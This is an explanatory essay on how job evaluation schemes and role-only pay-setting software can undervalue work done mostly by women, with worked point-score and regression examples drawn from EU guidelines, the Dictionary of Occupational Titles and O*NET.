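# Gender bias in job categories and AI systems that see only the job

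## Job evaluation and the claim that job data are neutral

Job evaluation is a formal procedure that ranks jobs by their demands in order to set pay, without assessing the people who hold them. Large employers use it partly because many of their jobs have no obvious market price. According to *Women, Work, and Wages*, a 1981 report by a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, this is because they fill some posts only from within, and because an employer that dominates its town more or less sets the going rate itself. Job evaluation is also used to apply laws on work of equal value. These laws require equal pay for different jobs that make equal demands overall, so someone has to compare the demands. The EU's 2023 Pay Transparency Directive requires employers to compare them on skills, effort, responsibility and working conditions, plus any other factor relevant to the particular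 job.

Software can now do some of the work of job evaluation. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), eleven language models estimated yearly salaries from details such as a job's title, occupation code, location and industry, with no information about any worker. People who call such a system neutral usually point out that it has no data on anyone's sex. Pay-equity researchers have argued since about 1980 that the factors, weights and grades used to compare jobs already reflect a lower valuation of work done mostly by women.

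### From a description to a wage

Ranking whole jobs by importance or sorting them into ready-made classes is quicker than counting points, but both methods rest on an overall impression. The points method scores each job on separate factors, the features that the scheme rewards, so an outsider can trace where a result came from. In the routine that the National Academies' committee described, which is still used, evaluators describe each job, rate the description on each factor, add up the ratings, and use the total to place the job in a pay class.

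This example applies a real job evaluation scheme to two invented jobs. A care assistant in a home for older people washes, dresses and lifts residents, notices when one of them is unwell, and calms those who are confused or frightened. A warehouse technician keeps the conveyors and forklifts running, traces faults and orders spare parts. The scheme comes from the *EU-wide guidelines on gender-neutral job evaluation and classification* (2026), published by the European Commission and the European Institute for Gender Equality (EIGE), an EU agency. It has fourteen subfactors under the four criteria and 1,200 points in all.

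Workers fill in a questionnaire, a few give interviews, and then a committee, typically of two to five people, writes a profile of what each job requires. The committee ignores anything else the current worker brings to the job. If a technician has an engineering degree that the job does not require, the committee does not count it.

Each member then privately rates the profile on every subfactor against written definitions, from level 0 to level 5 (8 for knowledge). The committee then meets to resolve differences between the ratings. Level 3 for physical skills covers the careful handling of "fine tools, materials or people", so both jobs reach it. Level 3 for responsibility for people includes responding to an individual's needs. The care assistant does this all day and so reaches it, while the technician at most helps new colleagues settle in and gets level 1. The care assistant gets level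 4 for psychosocial and emotional effort because of frequent exposure to emotionally charged situations.

Factor weights decide what a level is worth. The scheme puts 40 per cent of the points on skills, 35 on responsibility, 15 on effort and 10 on working conditions, and then divides each share among subfactors. Responsibility for people can earn at most 144 points and physical effort at most 48. If points rise in equal steps from level to level, a job's total is

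total = sum over all subfactors of (level ÷ top level) × maximum points

and level 3 on responsibility for people earns 3/5 × 144, or 86.4. A plausible set of ratings for the two jobs works out as follows.

| Subfactor | Maximum points | Care assistant: level | Points | Technician: level | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 144 | 3 | 54.0 | 4 | 72.0 |
| Interpersonal and communication skills | 96 | 3 | 57.6 | 2 | 38.4 |
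| Problem-solving | 96 | 2 | 38.4 | 3 | 57.6 |
| Planning and organisation | 72 | 2 | 28.8 | 2 | 28.8 |
| Physical skills | 72 | 3 | 43.2 | 3 | 43.2 |
| Responsibility for people | 144 | 3 | 86.4 | 1 | 28.8 |
| Responsibility for goods and equipment | 84 | 2 | 33.6 | 4 | 67.2 |
| Responsibility for information | 96 | 2 | 38.4 | 2 | 38.4 |
| Responsibility for money | 96 | 0 | 0.0 | 1 | 19.2 |
| Mental effort | 60 | 3 | 36.0 | 3 | 36.0 |
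| Psychosocial and emotional effort | 72 | 4 | 57.6 | 1 | 14.4 |
| Physical effort | 48 | 4 | 38.4 | 3 | 28.8 |
| Environment | 84 | 3 | 50.4 | 3 | 50.4 |
| Working hours and travel | 36 | 3 | 21.6 | 3 | 21.6 |
| Total | 1,200 | | 584.4 | | 544.8 |

The guidelines divide the 1,200 points into ten groups of 120. Both totals fall in the fifth group, which runs from 481 to 600, so the two jobs count as work of equal value although they earn their points for different things. Pay depends on the grade. In the guidelines' illustration, the lowest grade has a monthly midpoint of EUR 1,800 and each grade pays 15 per cent more than the one below, which gives the fifth grade a midpoint of EUR 3,148. Experience or good performance can move a worker up within a band of about a tenth either side of the midpoint, and this is the only step that considers the individual worker.

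These numbers are judgements, not measurements. The European Commission and EIGE offer their weights as an illustration and do not endorse them as a model, and the National Academies' committee judged that no absolute standard of a job's worth exists or is likely to. A single judgement can also decide a grade. The guidelines include a worked example about an invented clinic, small enough to use a simpler method in which two managers compare the jobs in pairs and give a point to the more demanding one. They disagree at first about the assistant nurses (five women) and the medical technicians (four men and one woman), but after reviewing the criteria they agree that the assistant nurses' job is slightly more demanding. In the score table, however, the point goes to the technicians, who finish with 4 points against 3 and land one grade higher, with a midpoint of EUR 5,019 a month against EUR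 4,364. This is probably a drafting error, but if the table had followed the managers' decision, the two jobs would have swapped grades.

### Different jobs, different pay

The clinic's staffing is typical of the wider labour market. EIGE's *Building Successful and Inclusive Organisations*, a policy brief that accompanies the guidelines, describes women as concentrated in lower-paid fields such as care, cleaning, hospitality, retail and administrative work, and in the lower-paid posts within those fields. Women are also a minority of managers. They held 35.2 per cent of managerial posts in the EU in 2024, up from 31.8 per cent ten years earlier, according to Eurostat figures reported by Dell'Omodarme (2026). In the EU's largest listed companies, women make up 23 per cent of executives and 9 per cent of chief executives, according to EIGE.

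Women in the EU earn on average 11.1 per cent less per hour than men, according to the latest Eurostat figure reported in The Brussels Times' *EU gender pay gap exposed as women earn 11.1% less than men*. The difference is almost EUR 3,900 a year for the average woman, according to a trade-union estimate published by Euronews (2026). In the United Kingdom, the Office for National Statistics put the gap among full-time employees at 6.9 per cent in April 2025. This measure is narrower because it excludes part-time staff.

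These gaps are unadjusted, which means, as Eurostat's *Gender statistics* explains, that they make no allowance for education, experience or type of job. They therefore combine women who earn less than men in the same job with women who earn less because they work in different jobs. Differences in jobs can account for nearly all of the gap at a given employer. The Irish Times' *Gender pay gap widens at Central Bank to 13.9 per cent* (2026) reports that the median gap at Ireland's Central Bank was 13.9 per cent in 2026, up from 0.8 per cent two years earlier. The bank attributed the widening to the uneven spread of women and men across its grades and said there was no pay inequality within roles. This is one employer's account of its own workforce, and its gap changed sharply in two years, so it is weak evidence of the size of the effect across an economy. The National Academies' committee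 had already concluded that, in the United States, occupations dominated by women usually paid less than those dominated by men, and that the difficulty of the work and the workers' qualifications and experience did not fully explain the difference.

Suppose a company employs 100 care assistants, 85 of them women, and 100 technicians, 10 of them women. It pays every technician EUR 3,620 a month, the midpoint of the sixth grade, and every care assistant EUR 3,148, the midpoint of the fifth. Women and men in the same job earn the same. Women at the company still earn 10 per cent less than men on average, and the whole gap comes from the difference in pay between the two jobs.

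### A system that never sees a person

Critics sometimes understate the case for calling job data neutral. A system that takes in only facts about a job gives everyone in that job the same score, whatever their sex. Changing the sex of any employee, or of all of them, changes no input and so no output. This follows from the system's inputs, so no test on past decisions could disprove it. A manager who sets pay person by person offers no such guarantee, because she knows who negotiated hard, took a year off or earned little in their last job.

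A defender of the scheme can further point out that the 15 men among the company's care assistants earn the care rate, and the 10 women among its technicians earn the technicians' rate. Nobody's pay would change if their sex were different, so it is hard to identify anyone the scheme treats worse because of sex. The scheme also helps women whose employer does treat them worse because of their sex, since the employer has to explain why one person earns less than another whose job has the same score.

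Official guidance praises job evaluation in much the same terms. The European Commission and EIGE say that, to avoid sex discrimination, jobs should be compared by their requirements rather than by individual characteristics. Employment New Zealand's *Evaluation of equitable jobs* calls job evaluation schemes "a clear and fair measure of the relative value of jobs".

Employment New Zealand also says that unintentional gender bias can enter while evaluators describe, analyse or rate a job, and the European Commission and EIGE warn evaluators that "even a 'neutral' system can reproduce inequalities". These warnings do not contradict the defender's argument, which concerns two people in one job and does not address how a scheme came to set lower pay for care work than for technical work. If the company pays care assistants less because women do the work, the 15 men among them lose money for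 the same reason as the women, and comparing individuals within the job would not reveal the bias.

### Deleting a field and deleting the person

Much of the debate about fairness in software concerns removing sex from data about individuals, which computer scientists call blinding or fairness through unawareness. For example, the designers of a system that recommends salaries from personnel files might delete the field for sex. But a file still contains a first name, a two-year career break at 31, a spell of part-time work and a previous salary. Each of these is a proxy, a feature that carries information about sex, so the system can still treat women and men differently.

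A role-only system has no such file, because its designers have removed the person and every individual attribute, including proxies. Only role-level features remain, such as the title, the duties, the required skills and perhaps the grade. The standard objection to blinding therefore does not apply in its usual form. A job title does carry information about sex, since 85% of care assistants in the invented company are women. But a role-only system cannot use that information to distinguish one care assistant from another. The information can matter only through the value the system puts on care work as a whole.

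Some role-level features, such as a job's grade or the average salary for its title, also reflect what employers decided to pay the people who did that work. These features describe no individual, so a designer can remove every name from the data and still keep the results of those decisions.

### Four meanings of "neutral"

In arguments about pay, "neutral" can mean at least four things. A job evaluation scheme may be *blind to sex* if it doesn't use anyone's sex as an input. It may be *consistent across jobs* if it applies the same factors, levels and weights to all of them. It may be *faithful to current pay* if its total scores rank jobs in the same order as their current pay. Or it may be *independent of who does the work* if each job would get the same score had the other sex always done it.

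Anyone can check blindness by reading the list of inputs. Consistency takes a little more work to check, and employers have often failed to meet it. The National Academies' committee found that many used one plan for shop-floor jobs and another for office jobs, which makes it hard to compare a mechanic with a clerk. To check faithfulness, one compares the evaluation totals with the payroll. Independence can't be checked against records, because it depends on what would have happened if history had been different.

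Job evaluation schemes are supposed to test pay, but many derive their factor weights by fitting a statistical model to the pay that jobs already receive, a technique known as policy capturing. The committee acknowledged that this has benefits for employers, since it largely preserves customary pay differences, disrupts less than a new hierarchy would and, where the wages come from the local market, helps the firm recruit. It also pointed out that weights fitted to wages carry over any bias in those wages. For the same reason, the European Commission and EIGE tell employers not to base new grades on existing salaries.

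The invented company shows that a scheme can be neutral in some of the four senses but not in others. The company pays technicians one grade more than care assistants and wants a scheme that gives the same result. It keeps every rating in the table above and changes three weights, though with only two jobs, many sets of weights would work. Psychosocial and emotional effort drops from 72 points to 0, responsibility for people falls from 144 to 72, and responsibility for goods and equipment rises from 84 to 228. The maximum is still 1,200. The care assistant now scores 541 and the technician 631, which puts them in the fifth and sixth groups, as on the payroll. Under the guidelines' weights, the care assistant scored 40 points more than the technician.

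The new scheme is blind to sex because nothing in it refers to a person. It is consistent because it scores both jobs on the same fourteen subfactors with the same weights, and it is faithful to current pay by construction. Whether it is independent of who does the work depends on why the company pays as it does. Suppose the company set the care rate decades ago at what it thought a woman would accept, and would have paid men in that job as much as the technicians. If men had done the care jobs, the two jobs would have had equal pay, the company would have had no reason to change the three weights, and the care assistant would have kept her 584 points. In that case, her score depends on the sex of the people who did the job before her, so the scheme fails the test of independence.

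One objection is that the guidelines' own weights fail too, because their designers took account of who does the work when they deliberately made the scheme recognise elements common in jobs that women mostly hold. The objection would be right if the guidelines awarded points because women hold the jobs, but not if they would give the same points to a male care assistant or a male-dominated occupation with the same emotional strain. The definitions are at least written that way, since each level describes a demand and applies to any job that makes it. How many points emotional strain deserves is still a value judgement, and employers could reasonably differ.

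A scheme can take its weights from pay and still be independent of who does the work. Suppose the company pays technicians more only because it cannot find enough of them, and would do the same if most technicians were women. Its payroll, its weights and both scores would be identical to those in the first story, so someone with the complete scheme, including every rating and weight, could not tell which of the two companies it came from. The scheme may still be a poor guide to what the jobs demand, though for a reason unrelated to sex, because EIGE's brief allows employers to consider market rates when they set pay but not when they value jobs.

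## Where the job ends and the person begins

The invented company changed three weights to rank its technicians above its care assistants. It could have produced the same ranking with the original weights by leaving some of the care work out of the job profile.

A profile records only what the job requires, so someone has to decide which of a worker's actions belong to the job before any points are awarded. Suppose the committee thinks of the care assistants who calm frightened residents as patient, kindly people. It then treats patience and kindness as traits of the workers and, following its own rule, leaves them out. The care assistant's level for emotional effort drops from 4 to the technician's 1, and her level for interpersonal skills drops from 3 to 2. If the committee also attributes her attention to each resident's needs to good nature, her level for responsibility for people drops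 from 3 to 1. Under the same weights that the European Commission and EIGE published, her total falls from 584.4 points, above the technician's 544.8, to 464.4, below it. She moves from the fifth grade to the fourth, and her monthly midpoint falls from EUR 3,148 to EUR 2,738.

### Skills that pass for personality

A system that sees only the role would receive the shorter profile. The committee treated empathy as a trait of the worker, so the role data omits it and the system cannot tell that the job requires it. Deleting names, career breaks and other personal details would not help, because the missing item is a demand of the job that was mistaken for a personal trait. The result would not look odd, because the system would have correctly scored the profile it received.

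The economist Prue Hyman (1988), in *Equal pay for work of equal value*, quotes an Australian women's legal group, which argued that people who assume caring comes naturally to women can conclude that nursing takes little acquired skill. The group argued that people can reason the same way about the nimble fingers of women on production lines and the conscientiousness of women who clean.

Even if an ability is natural, that does not justify leaving it out of a job evaluation. Men are on average stronger than women, largely for biological reasons, and job evaluation schemes have long awarded points for lifting because the job needs the strength, however the worker came by it. EIGE's *Understand gender bias*, a web page for evaluators, argues instead that people learn and develop soft skills and are not born with them. That is probably true of most such skills, but the case for counting them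 does not depend on it.

A more useful test of whether a quality belongs to the job is whether the work would go wrong without it. A cheerful technician is pleasant to have around, but a gloomy one can maintain the conveyors just as well. A care assistant whose manner frightens confused residents cannot wash or feed them, so her employer would have to move her. The test is harder to apply to a hotel receptionist, because the hotel may prefer warmth without strictly needing it, and two honest evaluators could disagree about whether it is part of the job.

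Evaluators can also make the opposite mistake and treat a fact about the workers as part of the job. The New Zealand Department of Labour's *Gender Bias in Job Evaluation* (2008) reprints advice from Britain's Equal Opportunities Commission against defining experience as length of service. Twenty years in a post should earn no points if a newcomer could learn the work in two months. A scheme that awards points for those years favours people with uninterrupted careers, more of whom are men.

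### The worker that a job assumes

Joan Acker, an American sociologist who had taken part in a pay-equity exercise for Oregon state employees, traced the problem to the idea of a job itself in *Hierarchies, jobs, bodies* (1990). Organisations treat a job as a set of tasks that exists before anyone is hired and that any competent person could do. But whoever designs the job has to assume something about the person who will do it, for example that he can arrive at a fixed time, stay late and work for decades without a long break. Acker argued that this supposedly universal worker is really a man, because the description fits only someone whose body and family make no claims on his working day. When a worker has to collect a child at five, people see this as her limitation rather than the result of a choice her employer made about the job.

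Working hours show how hard it is to remove this assumption from a scheme. The European Commission and EIGE list irregular or unpredictable hours among the demands that evaluators overlook in women's jobs, and their scheme awards points for them. The Equal Opportunities Commission warned that counting shift work as a working condition could discriminate against women. Both positions make sense, because points for night shifts help the women who already work nights in care homes but also raise the pay of jobs that mothers with nobody to look after their children cannot take.

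Acker's argument is theoretical and does not estimate how much pay is at stake. It also fits some jobs better than others. Employers have designed many jobs around women with children, such as part-time work in shops and school kitchens, and the assumption of a worker without care duties does not by itself explain why those jobs pay badly. A defender of Acker could reply that employers see such jobs as departures from the norm and value them less, but that further claim needs its own evidence.

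In *Masculine Defaults*, the psychologists Cheryan and Markus (2020) describe a similar pattern in recruitment and study. A masculine default is a quality associated with men that an organisation treats as normal or necessary. They observe that companies have anonymised résumés and still employ few women in technical work, which they attribute partly to standards that anonymising leaves in place. The computer science department at Harvey Mudd College, in California, used to reward students who could already program when they arrived, and these were more often men. It then split its introductory course by experience and taught its staff how to handle students who showed off. Women's share of its computing degrees rose from 10 per cent in 2006 to 55 per cent in 2016. Because the department changed several things at once, the effect of changing any one standard is unclear, and the figures cover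 degrees, not pay. Still, the department managed without early programming experience, which had looked like a requirement of the subject.

### Who decides what counts as skill

Schemes also need a definition of skill. Steinberg's *Social Construction of Skill* (1990) argues that people developed such definitions under particular historical conditions, and that the instruments that rely on them favour occupations that men dominate. Skill is still real, since nobody can safely dispense medicines without knowing the doses, but people decide which abilities to name and what counts as proof of them. The legal group that Hyman quotes says evaluators usually measured skill by apprenticeships and technical training, which existed mainly in industries where men worked. A woman who learned an equally difficult task from a colleague had no certificate, so she counted as less skilled on that measure.

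Job titles can carry the same judgement. The group paired titles it classed as male with titles it classed as female, such as salesman and shop assistant, technician and operator, and office manager and typing supervisor. It said the duties were the same in many cases, but offered no measurements to support this. If it was right about even some of the pairs, software that estimates pay from a title would treat the same job as two different jobs.

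In 1992 Ronnie Steinberg argued that the Hay system, which an American consultancy sold to large employers in many countries, favours management work. She said this was because its definitions grew out of managers' jobs and did not keep up as the workforce changed. The system scores jobs mainly on know-how, problem-solving and accountability. Know-how includes a scale for breadth of management, while skill in dealing with people has only three levels. Evaluators score problem-solving as a percentage of know-how, so points for managing also raise the problem-solving score. Accountability depends partly on how much money the job affects, which helps a purchasing manager more than a nurse whose mistake could kill a patient.

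A defender of the system could reply that managers' decisions affect more people and more money, so an employer has good reason to score their jobs highly. The consultancy has also published a suggested code of practice on equal pay for employers that use its scheme. A code can improve how evaluators apply a scale, but it cannot help much if the scale has too few levels to distinguish a tactful clerk from a nurse who tells parents that their child has died.

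### How a demand loses its points

Sometimes a job evaluation scheme has no factor for what a group of workers does. The European Commission and EIGE describe an invented utilities company whose scheme emphasises physical work, tools and equipment. Its technical support staff, mostly men, score well. Its customer service staff, mostly women, have to settle conflicts and handle several tasks at once. They score lower because the scheme covers neither demand.

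Compression is harder to spot, because the demand still appears in the scheme. In the scheme for the invented company, the care assistant earns 201.6 points, about a third of her total, from three separate subfactors: interpersonal skills, responsibility for people, and emotional effort. Combining all three into one 96-point subfactor called "dealing with people" would limit her to 96 points for them.

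Double counting does the reverse for demands that are common in men's jobs. The Equal Opportunities Commission illustrated it with two invented jobs, each scored from 1 to 10 on twelve unweighted factors, or 0 where a factor did not apply.

| Heading | Number of factors | Maintenance engineer | Company nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | 2 | 15 | 8 |
| Responsibility | 4 | 14 | 14 |
| Effort | 3 | 16 | 5 |
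| Conditions | 3 | 19 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 64 | 27 |

The three effort factors are lifting, strength and sustained physical pressure. A job that scores high on one will usually score high on the others, so the scheme counts roughly the same demand three times. If effort and conditions each had a single factor, scored at the average of its current three, the engineer's lead would shrink from 37 points to 17. The Commission then scored the two jobs on nine other factors, including mental effort and responsibility for people, and the nurse came out ahead, 54 to 53. The Commission made up the scores to illustrate its point, so the example shows that the choice of factors can reverse a ranking, but not how often this happens.

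The same criticism could apply to schemes that help care workers. Hyman notes that a group of closely related factors can carry more weight than the designers intended, and the care assistant's three subfactors for dealing with people are closely related. A designer can defend them by finding jobs that score high on one and low on another. A debt collector faces a lot of hostility but is not responsible for anyone's welfare, while a laboratory technician who checks blood samples may never meet the patients whose lives depend on the result. An employer can check its own scores to see whether it has enough such jobs.

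A factor can also be defined too narrowly, even when it has the right name. The European Commission and EIGE observe that schemes often define responsibility as supervising staff or managing budgets. The care assistant does neither, so she would score nothing for responsibility, although a resident could die if she missed the signs of an illness. An auditor who read only the list of factors would miss this problem, because responsibility is on the list.

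### The Dictionary of Occupational Titles

The US Department of Labor made several of these mistakes on a national scale. Its *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, first published in 1939, described thousands of occupations, and researchers came to treat it as the benchmark for what jobs involve. Analysts rated the complexity of each occupation's work with data, people and things. In the 1965 third edition, the lowest rating was "no significant relationship".

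Witt and Naherny (1975), in *Women's Work*, examined how the Dictionary treated traditionally female occupations. The subtitle, *Up From .878*, refers to the code for jobs that involved serving people but had no significant relationship to data or things. A National Academy of Sciences committee reviewed the Dictionary in 1980. Cain wrote the review's chapter on the quality of the data, *An Assessment of the Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, and found that a few examples were enough to justify the charge of sex bias. The analysts had rated nursery school teachers and practical nurses as having little or no relationship to data, people or things, and had rated a dog pound attendant's work as more complex. They had also decided that typists had no significant relationship to things, though a man who tended a typesetting machine did.

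Hyman quotes Steinberg and a colleague, Lois Haignere, who thought the raters saw childcare skills as qualities intrinsic to being a woman and so did not count them as job skills. This explains the nursery teacher's rating better than the typist's, since people don't generally think of typing as innate to women. Cain's chapter suggests a cause that covers both. The Department developed its scales in the 1950s using a sample of mostly manufacturing jobs, and the raters may have had no good way to rate other kinds of work.

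The fourth edition, published in 1977, abolished the "no significant relationship" rating and moved typing from the bottom of the scale for things to the third-highest level. Cain applied the old and new ratings to the same 60,441 people from a 1971 labour force survey. Under the new ratings, women in clerical and sales work were rated as doing more complex work with things, on average, than men in the same fields. Across the whole workforce, women's and men's average ratings were close. Cain concluded that the new ratings no longer undervalued women's work, but acknowledged that there was no outside measure of complexity to check them against.

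The conclusion is reasonable for the averages, but it does not settle the question for care work. Only the ratings for things changed substantially, so the new edition gave typists credit for working with machines but did nothing comparable for people who looked after children. The scale for people also remained crude. Sixty-three per cent of occupations were on its lowest level, which the Department labelled "taking instructions-helping", ranking helping someone no higher than following instructions.

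Women's jobs also had coarser categories. Processing, machine trades and benchwork, all factory work, had about 60 per cent of the Dictionary's 12,099 main titles but employed only 12 per cent of workers. Clerical and sales jobs had 8 per cent of the titles for 25 per cent of workers, and service jobs had 4 per cent for 16 per cent. An average service title therefore covered about twenty times as many workers as an average factory title. Part of the reason is that the analysts visited a disproportionate number of factories, and each job they analysed tended to produce a new title. About 67 per cent of the workplaces in Cain's sample of their visits were in manufacturing, against 8 per cent of all American workplaces.

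A coarse category gives its most demanding jobs the same rating as its least demanding ones, though it does not lower their average rating. A woman who moves from easy clients to violent ones may therefore keep her title, while a man who moves to a more difficult machine gets a new one. The division was not strictly by sex, because benchwork also employed many women. Cain could not rule out that factory jobs really are more varied, since nobody had a principle for deciding where one occupation ends and the next begins.

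The ratings for service jobs were also less reliable. Cain's team asked experienced analysts at seven field centres to rate 24 job descriptions, then estimated how much of the variation came from differences between occupations and how much from the choice of description or rater. On the strictest estimate, the reliability of the ratings for people was 0.91 for manufacturing jobs and 0.67 for service jobs (1 would be perfect). Only the ratings for strength were more reliable for service jobs. Random error does not lower ratings on average, but a statistical model that predicts pay from a noisy rating will usually give that rating too little weight.

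### What O*NET inherited

The Department replaced the Dictionary with O*NET, an online database first released in 1998 and now a common source of role-level features. According to the Pew Research Center, analysts produced O*NET's 2003 ratings from data the Department had collected for the Dictionary, mostly between the late 1970s and the early 1990s. The Department has since replaced those ratings with surveys of workers and new ratings by analysts.

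O*NET also reduced the difference in detail between factory work and other work by describing nearly all work less finely. Its first version had about 1,100 occupations, far fewer than the Dictionary's factory titles alone. The current total is roughly 970, according to Equitable Growth's *U.S. labor market data reveal that different job characteristics contribute*, and O*NET rates them on 128 skills, abilities and work activities. Nurses of the same kind, for example, share one set of ratings whether they work in a school or an intensive care unit.

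The ratings now cover care work. O*NET's skills include social perceptiveness and service orientation, and its activities include assisting and caring for others. But it has traditionally listed self-control and concern for others under a separate heading, work styles, which it defines as personal characteristics that affect how well someone does a job. The 128 elements do not include work styles. A designer who built a role-only system from those elements would have no rating for either quality, and would probably never notice because the system would include every skill on the list. O*NET therefore repeats only part of the Dictionary's fault, and a designer can correct much of it by adding work styles.

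### Rewriting the factors

If bias enters through definitions, people can write better ones. The UK's NHS did so in its Job Evaluation Scheme, in use since 2004. The scheme has a separate factor for emotional effort, with points for work such as giving people unwelcome news or caring for the dying. In 2026, the European Commission and EIGE went further with illustrative weights that can give emotional effort more points than physical effort.

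Their voluntary guidelines also cover the wording of profiles. They advise employers to replace "kind and friendly" with "ability to communicate with empathy and professionalism", and "natural multitasker" with a phrase about setting priorities and coordinating tasks, so that the profile describes what the job requires instead of the sort of person who usually does it. Before rating anything, evaluators write down who they picture when they read titles such as engineer, nurse and cleaner, and ask themselves why. The New Zealand Department of Labour's collection has a longer list of demands that evaluators tend to miss, including dealing with death, counselling someone through a crisis and controlling one's own reaction to disgusting situations.

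The better profile restores the 120 points that the invented care assistant lost. It would also help a role-only system by giving it a fuller description of the job. The Equal Opportunities Commission similarly considered computerised job evaluation "not inherently discriminatory" but only as good as the information it analyses. It advised employers to score benchmark jobs twice, once through the software's fixed questions and once from full written descriptions, and to compare the results for signs of sex bias.

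Even with better definitions, people still have to supply the facts. Hyman reports considerable evidence that women tend to under-describe their jobs and men to over-describe theirs, so a questionnaire can bring back the difference that the new factors were supposed to remove. Having trained analysts help workers fill it in may reduce the problem. Hyman also describes a "halo" effect, in which evaluators who know that a job pays badly expect less of it on every factor. According to *Promoting pay equity*, a guide from the UN's labour agency, the ILO, how an employer develops and applies a scheme matters at least as much as its technical contents.

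A committee with equal numbers of women and men may not be enough to remove gender bias from job evaluation. Cooper, Doverspike and colleagues (1987), in *Sex bias in job evaluation*, had men and women rate the importance of ten factors and found that the rater's sex explained little of the variation in ratings. This counts against the idea that male evaluators mark down women's work out of loyalty to their own sex, but men and women would also agree if they shared the same assumptions.

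Employers and unions also have to accept the results. Rubery, in *Joan Acker and Doing Comparable Worth*, describes how the Oregon exercise foundered when managers used it to marginalise the trade unions, and concludes from Acker's account that setting wages is always political. A redesigned scheme raises some jobs relative to others, and the people whose jobs lose their lead have reason to resist, even if the new definitions are good.

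Finally, evaluators can record a demand and still give it very little weight. In the NHS scheme, emotional effort is worth at most 25 points out of 1,000, while knowledge is worth up to 240. IWPR's *Revisiting Occupational Segregation and the Valuation of Womens Work* (2026), from an American research institute, argues that the value a society attaches to a skill depends partly on who has it and what they produce with it. In 1985, more than 25,000 New York State employees answered a detailed questionnaire about what their jobs involved. Their answers covered stress and contact with difficult clients, but neither made any difference to a job's salary grade once the researchers had allowed for its other demands.

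## How weights learned from pay bring sex back in

If a consultant had built a job evaluation scheme by fitting a statistical model to those New York salaries, the model would have given stress and difficult clients a weight close to zero, and the new scheme would still have given almost no credit for them. Policy capturing always carries this risk because it fits the weights to current pay. Software that learns to predict pay from job descriptions does much the same thing with far more data.

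### Fitting weights to pay

*Wage-Adjustment Approaches to Overcoming Discrimination*, a chapter of the National Academies' 1981 report *Women, Work, and Wages*, describes the technique. An employer lists factors that might explain its pay differences and scores its jobs on each one. It then runs a regression to find the weights that bring predicted pay as close as possible to actual pay, and keeps only the factors that add substantially to the prediction. The employer can use the resulting formula to set pay for new jobs and to find existing jobs that pay more or less than predicted.

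Most employers fit the weights to a sample of benchmark jobs, so the weights depend partly on which jobs are in the sample. The committee pointed out that a sample combining the best-paid manual jobs with the worst-paid office jobs would give the features of office work unusually low weights.

Regression usually reproduces the pay of the benchmark jobs well. The pay researcher Donald Schwab wrote in a 1984 paper for the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights that employers can get a close fit with a variety of factors. A close fit is therefore weak evidence that an employer has chosen the right factors, and no evidence that its pay was fair to begin with.

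The committee's main objection concerned sex composition, the share of a job's holders who are women. Men earn more than women on average, so a regression of pay on job factors gives some extra weight to factors just because they are common in men's jobs. It gives less weight to factors common in women's jobs for the same reason. This happens even if the employer gives the model no data on sex.

### An example with eight jobs

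An invented town council has eight jobs, with 100 people in each. M is 1 if a job includes responsibility for a budget and 0 if it does not. C is 1 if the job involves caring for people and 0 if it does not. There are two jobs for each combination of M and C. F is the share of women in a job:

F = 0.5 − 0.4M + 0.4C, plus 0.1 in one job of each pair and minus 0.1 in the other

Women are therefore rare in jobs with a budget and no care, and common in jobs with care and no budget. Yearly pay, in thousands of euros, is

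Y = 30 + 10M + 10C − 10F

The council pays EUR 10,000 for either demand. It also pays EUR 10,000 less for a job that only women do than for an equally demanding job that only men do. The example assumes this penalty, but in a real organisation a negative weight on F could have other causes.

The consultant fits a scheme to the council's pay using M and C and leaves out F. To see what happens, start from the general form of the pay equation, and split F into the part that M and C predict and a remainder, e:

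Y = a + b1·M + b2·C + c·F

F = d0 + d1·M + d2·C + e

Substituting the second line into the first gives

Y = (a + c·d0) + (b1 + c·d1)·M + (b2 + c·d2)·C + c·e

A regression on M and C alone gives the sums in brackets. Each factor's weight is what the council pays for that demand plus c times the factor's association with F. Here c is −10, d1 is −0.4 and d2 is 0.4. The weight on budget responsibility becomes 10 + 4 = 14, the weight on care 10 − 4 = 6, and the starting amount 30 − 5 = 25.

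The table shows, in thousands of euros, what each job pays now and what it would pay under the consultant's scheme and under a correction the committee proposed.

| Job | M | C | Women | Current pay | Scheme fitted without F | Corrected scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records clerk | 0 | 0 | 60% | 24 | 25 | 25 |
| Stores clerk | 0 | 0 | 40% | 26 | 25 | 25 |
| Purchasing officer | 1 | 0 | 20% | 38 | 39 | 35 |
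| Roads engineer | 1 | 0 | 0% | 40 | 39 | 35 |
| Nursery assistant | 0 | 1 | 100% | 30 | 31 | 35 |
| Home carer | 0 | 1 | 80% | 32 | 31 | 35 |
| Care home manager | 1 | 1 | 60% | 44 | 45 | 45 |
| Youth centre manager | 1 | 1 | 40% | 46 | 45 | 45 |
| Average for women | | | | 33.2 | 33.4 | 35.0 |
| Average for men | | | | 36.8 | 36.6 | 35.0 |

The consultant's scheme pays a purchasing officer EUR 39,000 and a nursery assistant EUR 31,000, although each job has one demand and the council pays EUR 10,000 for either. Men earn EUR 3,200 more than women on average. But everyone in a grade earns the same, so an audit that compared women and men within grades would find no pay gap.

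The scheme looks good on the usual measures. It explains 98 per cent of the variation in pay between the eight jobs and is never off by more than EUR 1,000. It is also slightly fairer than current pay, because it evens out the difference within each pair, which narrows the overall gap from EUR 3,600 to EUR 3,200. This fits the committee's expectation that paying jobs by their evaluation scores would generally reduce discriminatory differences to some extent.

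An employer might test such a scheme by checking whether women's jobs pay less than it predicts. The committee thought that tests based on existing schemes would probably understate discrimination, and at the council this test understates it by a lot. In each pair, the job with more women pays only EUR 1,000 less than predicted. Regressing these differences on F gives a penalty of about EUR 1,100 for an all-women job. The true penalty is EUR 10,000, but the test misses most of it because the scheme's weights already build it into the predictions.

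### The committee's correction

The committee's correction uses F while fitting the weights and neutralises it afterwards. If the consultant includes F in the regression, it recovers the council's pay equation exactly, with weights of 10 for budget responsibility, 10 for care and −10 for F. The consultant then replaces each job's own F with the average across all jobs, which is 0.5:

Y = 30 + 10M + 10C − 10 × 0.5 = 25 + 10M + 10C

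The purchasing officer and the nursery assistant now both earn EUR 35,000, which is also the average for women and for men. The total wage bill does not change. The final formula doesn't contain F, so the council can apply it without information about sex, but the consultant needed to know the sex composition of every job to produce it.

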